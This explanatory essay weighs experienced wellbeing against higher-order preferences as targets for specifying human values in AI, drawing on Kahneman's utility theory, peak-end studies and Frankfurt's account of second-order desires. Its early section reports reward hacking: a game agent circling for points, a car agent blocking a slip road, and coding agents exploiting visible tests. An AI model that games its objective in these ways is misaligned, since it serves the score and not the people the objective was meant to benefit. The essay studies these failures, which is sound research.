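# Experienced Wellbeing or Higher-Order Preferences as the Specification of Human Values for AI

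## What it means to specify human values for an AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on people's behalf needs some standard for telling better results from worse ones. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training such systems, the standard is a numerical score, and the system tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Somebody has to decide what earns the score, and a value specification states what the AI should count as good for people. It can be an equation, a model fitted to thousands of human judgements, or a document in plain English.

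Two approaches to specifying human values have long roots in philosophy and economics. One reduces human values to a single quantity, how good people's experience feels from moment to moment. The other builds them from people's preferences, including preferences about their own preferences. The two approaches give the same answer in much of ordinary life, since people mostly enjoy what they want and don't mind wanting it. They give different answers about habits, cravings and products that are hard to stop using, which an AI assistant will encounter every day.

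### Why small errors matter more as optimisers improve

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved. Modern examples of a badly specified goal are usually less serious. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI agent that was trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system scores well by exploiting a gap between the score and what its designers intended.

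A toy example shows why a better optimiser can make such a gap worse. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines that people care about two things, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and that the true value of a state of the world is x + y. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. In the best possible state, x and y are both about 3.32, and their total is about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise happiness alone.

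Suppose happiness (x) and beauty (y) both start at 3, for a total of 6. At first the system can raise happiness with spare resources, and if it stops when x reaches about 3.58, the total rises to about 6.58. A stronger optimiser pursues the same specification further, taking resources away from beauty until y is zero and x is about 4.25, which lowers the total to about 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. If a person cares about several attributes of the world and the objective mentions only some of them, then an optimiser that settles on a final state drives every unmentioned attribute to its lowest possible value. Under a further condition, the person ends up below any given level of value, provided the unmentioned attributes can fall far enough. That proviso matters. Neth points out that in his own example, a world that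 starts at x = 2 and y = 2 ends slightly better off (4.25 against 4) because beauty can't drop below zero. He also objects that the further condition excludes every value function with a floor on how bad things can get. So the theorem shows how an incomplete objective can do harm, but not that every incomplete objective does.

An objective can go wrong even when it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant agent whose objective rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind are still maximised by sacrificing satisfaction entirely, because they trade one against the other at the wrong rate. In another of their models, a railway junction has four possible settings. An objective can match human values exactly on three of them but rank the fourth, which causes a crash,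 highest, so a strong optimiser would choose the crash. These proofs show that bad objectives exist close to good ones, but, as Cross and colleagues stress, they don't estimate how often training would produce one.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also attribute the danger to competence. Under their model's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent that acts at random on an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone black out a city. They add that most known reward hacking is benign, and that limiting capability by the right amount makes the results valuable as well as safe.

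Experimental results are more mixed than the theorems. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine deliberately flawed objectives for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different strengths on them. Five of the objectives led to worse true results, and the other four did not. In four of the five harmful cases, the damage came through a sudden change in behaviour as the models grew. In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its objective was high average speed, although the real goal was short journeys. Smaller models merged, but larger ones parked the car on the slip road, which kept the other cars moving fast and left its own passengers stuck.

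Recent coding agents seem to show the reverse, though the evidence partly reflects differences in skill. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap between the two pass rates was smaller for stronger models, though never zero, and the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. Skill affects this gap because a weak model that can't build a working database fails the hidden tests without having exploited anything. Stronger models can also work out from the specification what the developer wanted, but that ability is separate from the effect of training on a score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that declines to infer any general effect of model size, cites one comparison within a model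 family in which the exploit rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for a variant trained with reinforcement learning.

A more capable system may be better at understanding what people meant, but it is also better at finding the errors in a fixed objective. How much the second ability matters depends on how strongly the system optimizes the objective and on what the objective leaves out.

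### Utility, desires and endorsement

Economists and AI researchers usually call the quantity to be maximised utility, but the word has had two meanings. For Jeremy Bentham and the early utilitarians, it concerned pleasure and pain. Twentieth-century economists largely set feelings aside and used it for a number that ranks options by what a person chooses. Instant utility is how good or bad a person's experience feels at one moment, and experienced utility is the total over a period of time. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, as inferred from their choices. For someone who always orders dessert but rarely enjoys it, dessert has high decision utility and little experienced utility.

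Choices come from desires, and people have desires at more than one level. A first-order desire is for something other than one's own desires, such as smoking, sleeping or eating a biscuit. A higher-order preference is about which desires to have or to act on. For example, a smoker may wish the craving would go away, and a man who finds exercise dull may wish he looked forward to it.

Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a desire, an experience or a change in herself. It need not depend on how pleasant the thing is. A daughter grieving at her father's funeral may feel dreadful and still not want the grief taken away.

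### The woman and her phone

A woman lies in bed scrolling through short videos. She enjoys them and night after night chooses them over sleep, but she wishes she didn't want to watch them. The AI assistant on her phone can pick the next video, suggest something else, close the app at midnight or help her change the habit. What it should do depends on which facts about her its value specification includes.

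If the specification is her pleasure, the assistant should arrange whatever makes her experience feel best. That may mean more videos, funnier ones, or a different pastime that she would never have picked but would enjoy more. If the assistant also considers how she feels the next day, her tiredness at work counts against the videos, but only by how unpleasant it feels. Her wish to be rid of the habit doesn't count in itself.

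If the specification is her choices, the assistant should keep giving her videos, because she has shown several hundred times that she prefers them. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the thirtieth video is as much fun as the third, as long as she keeps choosing it.

If the specification is her higher-order preference, the assistant should help her stop wanting to scroll. Locking the app would not be enough, because she wishes not to have the desire, and a lock would only keep her from acting on it.

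So the same woman gives three different instructions on the same night, and none of them rests on a factual mistake. Each is open to objection, but her enjoyment is real, her choices are her own, and a wish she voices at breakfast isn't obviously more authoritative than what she does at midnight.

### What is good for her, and what to build

Deciding which of the three is good for her requires a theory of wellbeing, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonism holds that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes. Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are actually fulfilled; *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls it perhaps the most popular theory of wellbeing. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy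 them.

Higher-order preferences bear on a dispute within the second theory, desire theory, rather than forming a fourth. The dispute is over whether all the desires a person actually has count, or only those she would have under better conditions. The woman wants to scroll and also wants not to want to. A desire theorist has to say whether the second desire is just one more to add to the sum or has some authority over the first.

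Even if philosophers settled all this, engineers would still have to make a design choice about what the assistant should pursue. The target has to hold up under errors in the data, strong optimisation, and disagreement among the people it serves. A convinced hedonist could therefore refuse to build a machine that maximises measured pleasure, on the grounds that a strong optimiser would exploit errors in the measurement. And someone who thinks hedonism is false might still want the assistant to monitor the woman's mood, because low mood is often a sign that something else is wrong.

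Gabriel separates six possible targets:

- what a person instructs
- what she intends by the instruction
- what her behaviour reveals that she prefers
- what she would want if she were rational and informed
- what is in her interest
- what the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it

His case against the third shows how a design test differs from a philosophical one. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, so a machine can't identify the right one by observation alone. This problem would remain even if desire-satisfaction theory were true. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving little weight to the future, and people who have had little may learn to want little. These objections raise doubts about whether satisfying a person's preferences would do them any good.

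The fourth target deals with some of the bad choices, but it requires designers to filter what they observe, using some view of what counts as rational. The fifth guards against self-harm but leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

A theory of wellbeing can be true even if most people reject it, but an assistant built on it would impose it on all of them. For Gabriel, the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, which does not require identifying the true moral theory. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, moves the question towards governance, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should support human flourishing without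 picking one theory of wellbeing. This avoids imposing a single theory, but an assistant that must choose one next video still needs some way to weigh the theories when they conflict.

The two questions aren't fully independent. Whether a specification contains an error depends on what is good. In the happiness-and-beauty example, the specification is wrong only if beauty matters apart from the happiness it brings. A hedonist would deny that it does and say the system had maximised the right thing. The engineering method can also favour some values over others. Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning, which maximises a total over time, suits theories with the same structure, such as utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights. He doubts that engineers can perfect the method first and add whichever values they like afterwards.

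### What alignment researchers have assumed

Much of the research on value alignment leaves the word "values" undefined. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Five of the co-authors annotated the papers, with two of them reading each one against a list of 13 questions.

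Of the papers reviewed, 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences were used to represent values in 82 percent of the papers, and principles in 9 percent. About 87 percent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 91 percent did not name a particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

These figures need some care because the four starting papers all concern learning from human preferences or feedback, so the papers that cite them were likely to lean the same way. Smart and colleagues find the utility-maximisation figure unsurprising, since utility maximisation comes with the method. The annotators also disagreed a fair amount about whether a paper defines value. They gave the same answer 75 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. (Kappa runs low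 when most answers are the same, as they were here; a measure that adjusts for this gives 0.50.) Agreement on preferences versus principles was better, at 85.5 percent with a kappa of 0.47, so the finding that papers rely on preferences is more reliable, at least for this part of the field.

In this literature, "preference" usually means a choice between two responses, typically made by a person but increasingly by another AI model. Developers train the system to produce more responses like the chosen ones. The data therefore measure decision utility. Applied to the woman in bed, this method would record that she chose the next video over the suggestion to sleep. It would record how the video felt, and whether she wanted to be someone who wanted it, only if somebody asked her.

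## Experienced utility: value as the sum of how moments feel

If somebody asked the woman every minute until she fell asleep how she felt, her answers would form a record of her feelings that her choices don't provide. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) presents an influential theory of how to turn such a record into a single number. Economists had dropped Bentham's notion of utility because they thought that nobody could measure feelings, and that nobody needed to, since rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them.

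Kahneman and colleagues show that choices can fail to reflect how experiences feel by imagining a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten it, so he doesn't care which he uses. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility. An AI that learned his values only from his choices would have no reason to throw the faulty one away.

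### Five kinds of utility

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish five kinds of utility, which can be illustrated with a holiday. Instant utility is how good the trip feels to the traveller at each moment, measured from her reports on the spot or from physical signs. An economist might infer the trip's decision utility from what she would pay to go again. Predicted utility is how good she expects the trip to feel, and remembered utility is how pleasant she later judges it to have been overall. Total utility is calculated by applying a rule to the full record of her instant utility. It provides a standard for the other measures because it measures how good the trip was as an experience, even if she remembers it wrongly.

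The record of how moments feel can extend beyond the event itself. One of their examples of an outcome is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it, so the pleasure of reliving the trip counts too.

### When the total is a sum

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continuously plotted a person's pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be her total happiness over the period. Kahneman and colleagues identify the assumptions needed for that area to be the right total.

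A utility profile f gives a level of instant utility f(t) for every time t in an episode, with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Write f & g for the profile f followed directly by g, and f ≽ g for "f has at least as much total utility as g". The formal theorem covers all bounded, measurable profiles that fit within some maximum duration M, with levels from an interval that contains zero. (Boundedness keeps feelings finite, and measurability excludes curves too irregular to have an area.) It has five conditions:

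- The ranking ≽ is a weak order. One can compare any two profiles, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. This assumes that no two experiences are too different to rank.
- The ranking is continuous. Suppose a series of profiles of equal length approaches f, so that the largest gap at any moment shrinks to zero. If g ranks strictly above f, then from some point on g also ranks strictly above the profiles in the series, and the same holds for "below". This rules out a sharp threshold past which pain suddenly outweighs any amount of milder pain.
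- Axiom 1 concerns neutral time. Joining a wholly neutral profile to f leaves its total utility unchanged, so an hour of feeling nothing in particular adds nothing and takes nothing away.
- Axiom 2 concerns single moments. If f(t) is at least as high as g(t) throughout, then f ≽ g. Making a moment feel better can never make the whole worse, even if the pleasure comes from watching somebody's humiliation.
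- Axiom 3 concerns whole stretches. If f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g, whenever the joined profiles fit within M, and a strict ranking stays strict. This assumes that what comes before or after a stretch of experience doesn't change what the stretch is worth.

These conditions hold if and only if there is a continuous, nondecreasing function v, with v(0) = 0, such that f ≽ g exactly when

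∫ v(f(t)) dt ≥ ∫ v(g(t)) dt.

The theorem uses the function v because it doesn't assume that ratings are evenly spaced. A patient's 8 may be worse than her 4 without being twice as bad, and v converts the ratings into amounts that can be added. The function is unique except for the choice of unit, so multiplying it by any positive number changes nothing.

The proof depends mainly on Axiom 3. Kahneman and colleagues divide the maximum duration into three or more equal intervals and consider profiles that stay constant within each. Under Axiom 3, each interval can be judged separately, and an earlier result by the economist W. M. Gorman then gives a sum with one term per interval. By Axiom 1, an interval at a given level is worth the same wherever it falls in otherwise neutral time, so every term uses the same function. Axiom 2 makes that function nondecreasing. Finer intervals, together with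 continuity, turn the sum into an integral.

Adding up the raw ratings requires a stronger assumption, Axiom 4: raising instant utility by the same constant for equally long periods in two profiles must not change their ranking. Going from 8 to 7 on a pain scale then matters as much as going from 2 to 1. This assumption makes v linear. Suppose an episode has level x in one half and 0 in the other. It is as good as an identical copy, and by Axiom 4 the two remain equally good if the neutral half of the original and the x half of the copy are each raised by e. So v(x) + v(e) = v(x + e) for all such levels, and a nondecreasing function can satisfy this only if it is linear. Under the same technical conditions, Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if the plain integral of instant utility ranks the profiles.

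A person's choice between a hard walk and a book for the afternoon depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, which seems to contradict Axiom 3. Kahneman and colleagues agree that the morning matters, but answer that their profiles list feelings, not activities. If tennis has made the walk exhausting, the exhaustion already appears in the afternoon's instant utility. This answer covers carry-over effects that she feels, but not the view that a life that gets better is worth more than one with the same moments in reverse order, since the theory counts only the time spent at each level of instant utility.

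The theory also gives early and late moments equal weight. For the woman with the phone, an unpleasant minute at work tomorrow counts as much as an equally pleasant minute in bed tonight. She may well discount tomorrow when she chooses at midnight. Kahneman and colleagues see equal weighting as an advantage, because many self-destructive habits bring benefits at once and harm later.

### How memory can favour more pain

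Suppose a short medical procedure causes pain of 2, 5 and 8 in successive minutes, and a long one causes pain of 2, 5, 8, 4 and 1. The totals are 15 and 20. Even if the steps on the pain scale are unequal, the long procedure is no better, because it contains all the pain of the short one plus two more painful minutes.

People tend to remember such episodes differently. Kahneman and colleagues found that the average of the most intense moment and the final moment predicts remembered utility well, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. This average is 8 for the short procedure and 4.5 for the long one, so a patient who went by memory would choose the long procedure and suffer more total pain. Average pain per minute would also mislead, since it is 5 in the short procedure and 4 in the long one. An AI that aimed to lower average pain could therefore do so by adding mild pain at the end.

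Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman tested the rule with sixteen short, plotless film clips. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes, and viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt as they watched. The peak-end average correlated with their later ratings at .77 for pleasant clips and .69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for it, the correlations with duration were only .06 and −.02, a result they call duration neglect. Longer unpleasant clips did get worse ratings before that adjustment, but discomfort tended to rise during a clip, so the longer versions also had worse peaks and endings.

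Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman then studied patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. The patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged the total amount of pain. That judgement correlated at .67 with the peak-end average and at .03 with duration, although the procedures varied considerably in length (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13).

These correlations don't show whether changing the end of a procedure would change the memory of it. To test this, Redelmeier and colleagues (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned half of 682 patients to a longer procedure, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time after the examination. Patients were not told about the extra time, which was mildly uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what came just before. Patients then ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant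 experiences, with eight as the worst. The average rank was 4.1 in the longer group and 4.6 in the other. About half of the patients returned for a repeat examination over a median of 5.3 years. The odds of returning were 1.41 times as high in the longer group (P = 0.038), after adjustment for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings. The trial shows fairly clearly that the longer ending improved how patients remembered the procedure, but its effect on whether they returned years later is less certain.

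In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) directly tested which of two painful experiences people would choose to repeat. In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. Half did the short trial first. Later, 69 percent of the 32 participants chose to repeat the long trial.

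The result depended on whether people felt the improvement. Of the 21 participants whose pain fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt no clear improvement, 5 chose it. In a repeat with 37 new participants, who did not report their pain during the trials, 65 percent chose the long trial. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer.

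### What these studies say about choice

The experiments undermine the idea that people's choices reveal which experience felt better. They also show that we can test whether people maximise experienced utility, and in the cold-water study most didn't. People can also err in predicting what they will like. In two further experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants could not foresee how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated exposure.

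It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary life. Kahneman and colleagues call their findings illustrative because the episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A rule that fits a colonoscopy may not fit a month of using an app, which involves boredom, fun, guilt and many decisions.

The studies also don't settle whether experience matters more than choice. Someone who picks the long cold-water trial has made a mistake if she wanted less pain, and there is good evidence that participants did want less, since they all pulled their hands out as soon as the experimenter let them. In unpublished experiments, people who compared imaginary short and long episodes side by side almost always chose the one with less pain. But those choices are also preferences, so the evidence supports correcting people's choices by what they would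 prefer if they saw the options clearly, at least as much as it supports replacing preferences with feelings.

The colonoscopy trial shows why a designer would have to decide what an AI should optimise. An AI trained on patients' satisfaction ratings would learn to add the extra minute, while one that minimised pain during the procedure would remove it. An AI that minimised suffering over patients' whole lives would need data on how much illness the additional repeat examinations prevented. None of these objectives depends on whether patients would agree to a longer procedure for the sake of a better memory.

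Kahneman and colleagues say they aren't arguing for paternalism, though they reject one argument against it, that people generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the risk that people with coercive power will abuse it are sounder reasons for leaving others alone. Both reasons would still apply to an assistant that predicted the woman's moods better than she could.

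### Why a designer might choose experience

One argument for experienced utility starts from an imagined machine that has plans and something like desires but feels nothing. Many people find it hard to see how frustrating those desires could be bad for the machine. Hedonism explains this simply by holding that a being without experience has no welfare. Someone who thinks that fulfilled desires are good in themselves has to explain why the machine's desires don't count, or accept that they do.

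A preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy preferences rather than maximise pleasure, can reply that hedonism also depends on preferences, because pain is bad only when the person feeling it wants it to stop. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia seem to lack that desire. They say that they still feel pain but no longer care about it, and morphine can have a similar effect.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the bare sensation makes pain bad. But instant utility measures how unpleasant an experience is, and someone with pain asymbolia could truthfully report a strong sensation that isn't unpleasant. The hedonist and the preference utilitarian then disagree about whether unpleasantness is just a desire for the experience to stop. Even if it is, a person feels that desire, and it is about her present experience. It doesn't follow that her welfare also depends on desires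 she never feels, or on desires about events she will never hear of. Someone could accept the whole reply and still care only about felt satisfaction and frustration, which is close to hedonism.

With experienced utility, the designer also doesn't have to rank desires. The woman wants another video and wants to stop wanting videos, but the assistant doesn't have to decide which desire represents her. It only has to estimate how tonight and the following days would feel to her under each option. But her wish to be rid of the habit then counts only through the feelings it produces, such as regret in the morning. If a drug removed the regret and left the habit, her problem would count as solved under this specification.

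Finally, feelings may be measurable. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and pain with loudness, which is just as private but which psychologists have long studied. Reported loudness rises with physical intensity in an orderly way that is similar across people, as do the reported pleasantness of sugar solutions and pain of electric shocks. Researchers can supplement reports with facial expressions and other physical signs, or use a beeper to ask people how they feel at intervals through the day. Kahneman and colleagues call measurement "a difficult technical problem, not a hopeless quest". Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for visible signs of human happiness, but a measure good enough for research can fail once a strong optimiser has reason to raise the reading.

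### Can one scale hold every feeling?

Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment" has first made experienced utility a relevant criterion. They say this is true of some human outcomes and not others, but they don't explain how to make the judgment.

In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) proposes that a measure of experienced utility must be comprehensive, capturing everything a person feels at a given moment. Most measures probably don't do this. If a researcher asks a guest how happy she is at a party, she may report how much she is enjoying the party and leave out her worry about a medical test. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. Bentham listed fourteen kinds of pleasure, from the pleasures of sense to those of piety, and held that one could weigh them all against each other. Read accepts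 that Bentham may have been right, but doubts that any existing instrument weighs them.

Read also asks for personal independence, meaning that an episode would add the same amount to any life and change nothing else in it. He can't think of an episode that qualifies, because people look forward to events, remember them and change because of them. He still doubles up when he recalls a painful colonoscopy he had as a doctoral student. Measuring for longer captures more of these effects, but only measuring a whole life would capture them all. Read provisionally concludes that there may be very few cases, or none, in which one can use experienced utility with confidence.

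Read's argument doesn't refute the 1997 theorem, because if a bad memory spoils an afternoon ten years later, the pain belongs to that afternoon's profile and the integral over the whole life includes it. But the argument does undermine the use of short samples. An assistant that records the woman's mood for an hour after each video has measured only that hour. To compare options by her experienced utility, it would have to predict how each would affect her feelings for years, including through the habits she forms. Hedonists have always needed such predictions, which aren't measurements, though perhaps an AI could make them better than people can.

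Read also gives the example of the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master painting and got nothing for it. A perfect record of his feelings might show less total utility than the record of a contented man who did nothing remarkable, and van Gogh might still have preferred his own life. This objection is to counting only experience, so measuring experience better wouldn't answer it. A committed hedonist will say that such a preference would be mistaken, or that what matters in his life is the pleasure his paintings gave other people. But she can't use the theorem to support either reply, because it applies only to people who already agree to judge lives by how they feel.

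### Comparing one person's feelings with another's

An AI that serves more than one person also has to compare their feelings. Suppose it can play music in a shared office, which would raise Ann's instant utility by 3 and lower Ben's by 4. If their scales match, silence is better. If a point on Ann's scale represents 1.5 times as much feeling as a point on Ben's, her gain is worth 4.5 of his points, and music is better. The theorem doesn't determine which is true, because it doesn't fix the unit of v for each person.

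Kahneman and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that people share a scale. One is the neutral point. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a pail of warmer water, after a while both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same at both temperatures, and they think a similar point exists for pleasure and pain. A shared neutral point may give everyone's scale the same zero, but it doesn't establish that the units are the same size.

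The other evidence comes from the colonoscopy study. For 53 patients, an observer, rather than the patient, estimated the discomfort each minute. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated at .71 with the patients' own ratings afterwards, and physicians' overall ratings correlated with the patients' at .67. This strong agreement suggests that people use rating scales in similar ways. But an observer can only go by outward signs such as grimaces and groans. If two patients groan alike but one feels twice as much pain, the observer may give them the same rating, and they may give themselves the same rating too.

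The theorem also assumes that a person uses the same scale throughout her life. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this probably fails when the situations are very different, as when comparing her experiences as a baby and as an adult. The assumption is much safer for an assistant that compares her Tuesday evening with her Wednesday morning.

### Does the brain have a common currency for values?

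Some AI alignment researchers hope that neuroscience will provide the single scale by measuring valence, the positive or negative quality of a mental state. Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, argues that preferences describe human values at the wrong level. He says preferences are mostly patterns that an observer finds in decisions after the brain has made them. He takes values to be the inputs to the process that makes the decisions, and his best guess is that those inputs are valence. If he is right, specifying human values is partly a neuroscience problem.

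Worley set out a fuller version in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, which draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Carruthers presents evidence that a single brain network handles good and bad feelings of very different kinds. Paracetamol, for example, blunts physical pain, grief and pleasure, and a moderate pain can feel pleasant to someone who expected worse. The network seems to provide a common scale for decisions, which lets a person weigh a better salary against a longer commute. In Worley's model, many control systems in the brain each produce a valence for the world as the person perceives it, and a further function combines these into one number that ranks possible worlds. He defines an AI's alignment with a person by comparing its utility function with that ranking. He acknowledges that the model depends on future neuroscience proving him right, and that it gives a person's values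 only at one instant.

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) make a related academic proposal in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*. They recast goals and values as affective taxis (taxis is the biological term for movement towards or away from a stimulus). *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than either proposal and traces people's values to rules of thumb that reliably raise valence in the long run.

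Charlie Steiner, replying to Worley, accepted that the brain plausibly computes a single currency and uses it to rate most decisions, but denied that this makes valence the same thing as human values. He argued that when people talk about their values they mean things like preferences, tastes and intentions, which belong to a higher level of description, and that an AI should learn them at that level. Rohin Shah doubted that the research was necessary. He wrote that he and his friends are all confused about human values, yet he would be broadly happy with superintelligent AI systems that were like his friends. Worley expected such a system to optimise so hard that small differences between its values and Shah's would become serious. Shah answered that Worley had asserted this more than argued for it, and that understanding what produces a thing can be harder than understanding the thing itself,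 as people are easier to model than evolution.

A commenter on *Values, Valence, and Alignment* argued that most people don't want heroin, even if it would maximise some signal in their brains, but would probably want it if they had grown up on it. So even if valence shaped everything a person wants, that person could still firmly refuse to maximise valence, and the commenter regards this refusal as a perfectly valid preference. Worley replied that a detailed model of the brain would at least reduce the guesswork in finding out what people want. That may be true, but it treats valence as evidence of people's preferences, which is a weaker claim than that valence is what people value.

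"Valence" also has two meanings. It can mean how good an experience feels, which is instant utility. In *Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023), it means a number that the brain attaches to a thought, which determines whether the person acts on it. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, she probably gets up, however little she enjoys it. Valence in this sense is closer to decision utility than to pleasure, and wanting and liking can occur separately in the brain. Evidence that people compare options on a single scale when they choose is therefore not evidence that they care only about pleasant feeling.

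Byrnes believes that everything people want or approve of is built from valence, but he doesn't define a person's values as whatever has the most of it. He would find out someone's values by asking her and writing down the answer. He describes a smoker for whom the thought of a cigarette has positive valence and the thought of being someone who craves cigarettes has negative valence. Whether he lights up depends on which thought comes to mind and how strong its valence is. Both thoughts can be measured by valence, but an assistant that knew the exact amounts could only predict what he would do next and still wouldn't know whether to hand him the lighter.

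## Higher-order preferences: value as what people want to want

A smoker who wishes they didn't crave cigarettes has a preference about a preference. Frankfurt (1971), a philosopher writing about free will, gave an account of such preferences that philosophers and AI researchers have since built on. He thought that other animals have desires, make choices and perhaps even deliberate, but that only humans seem able to want to have different desires.

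### Three addicts

A person has many first-order desires at once, and most of them never lead to action. Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the desire that moves her to act, or would move her if she acted. If someone intends to spend the evening on his tax return but watches football instead because his desire to watch it is stronger, his will in Frankfurt's sense is to watch football.

A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, so giving it to him would not satisfy any of his desires. He may even arrange things so that he can't take it.

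More often, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and his example is a man who wants to be motivated by his desire to concentrate on his work. The man must already have that desire, and he has the will he wants only if it is what moves him to work. If he works only because he is afraid of his manager, he doesn't have that will.

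An AI could get both cases wrong. If it took "he wants to want it" as a stronger form of "he wants it", it would give the doctor the drug. If it took the finished work as proof that the other man had the motives he wanted, it would overlook the fear.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same irresistible physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but he always ends up taking the drug. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for any creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. A wanton can reason well about how to get the drug, but never considers whether he wants to act on his desire for it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if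 the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

All three take the drug, so an AI that looked only at how often they took it couldn't tell them apart. An objective built from higher-order preferences would favour removing the unwilling addict's craving and preserving the willing addict's. It gives no answer for the wanton. Frankfurt puts all very young children and all nonhuman animals in that class, and says that adults act wantonly to varying degrees. Few people have any view on whether they would like to prefer tea to coffee. Higher-order preferences therefore can't be a complete value specification, and an AI that used them would need first-order desires, or some other standard, for everything they don't cover.

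The willing addict also shows that higher-order preferences don't always favour health or good sense. Frankfurt says that a second-order volition need not express a moral view, and that a person may form one capriciously and without serious thought. His theory is about freedom and what it is to be a person, and he doesn't claim that fulfilling second-order volitions is what makes a life go well. He does think that someone with the will he wants enjoys a kind of satisfaction, and that someone without it may feel like a bystander to his own actions.

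### From wanting to want to valuing

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, showed in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974) that such attitudes fit into a formal theory of choice. In his version of decision theory, people rank propositions, and "I prefer A to B" is itself a proposition, so a person can rank it too. Let S stand for smoking and N for not smoking, and write ≻ for "is preferred to". A reluctant smoker has the preferences

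S ≻ N and (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N).

The two preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is between two ways of acting and the second is between two states of his own mind. An AI that found both in the same person would have no reason to dismiss either as a mistake in the data.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen extended the idea to whole rankings. He complained that economists gave each person a single preference ordering and expected it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He proposed that people also rank the rankings. For example, a commuter might have one ranking of car, bus and bicycle by comfort, another by pollution, and a third that describes how she actually chooses. She may wish that her choices were closer to the pollution ranking. Comparing whole rankings has a practical advantage because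 desires are often linked. A man who would like to care less about money might hesitate if he would also care less about his work.

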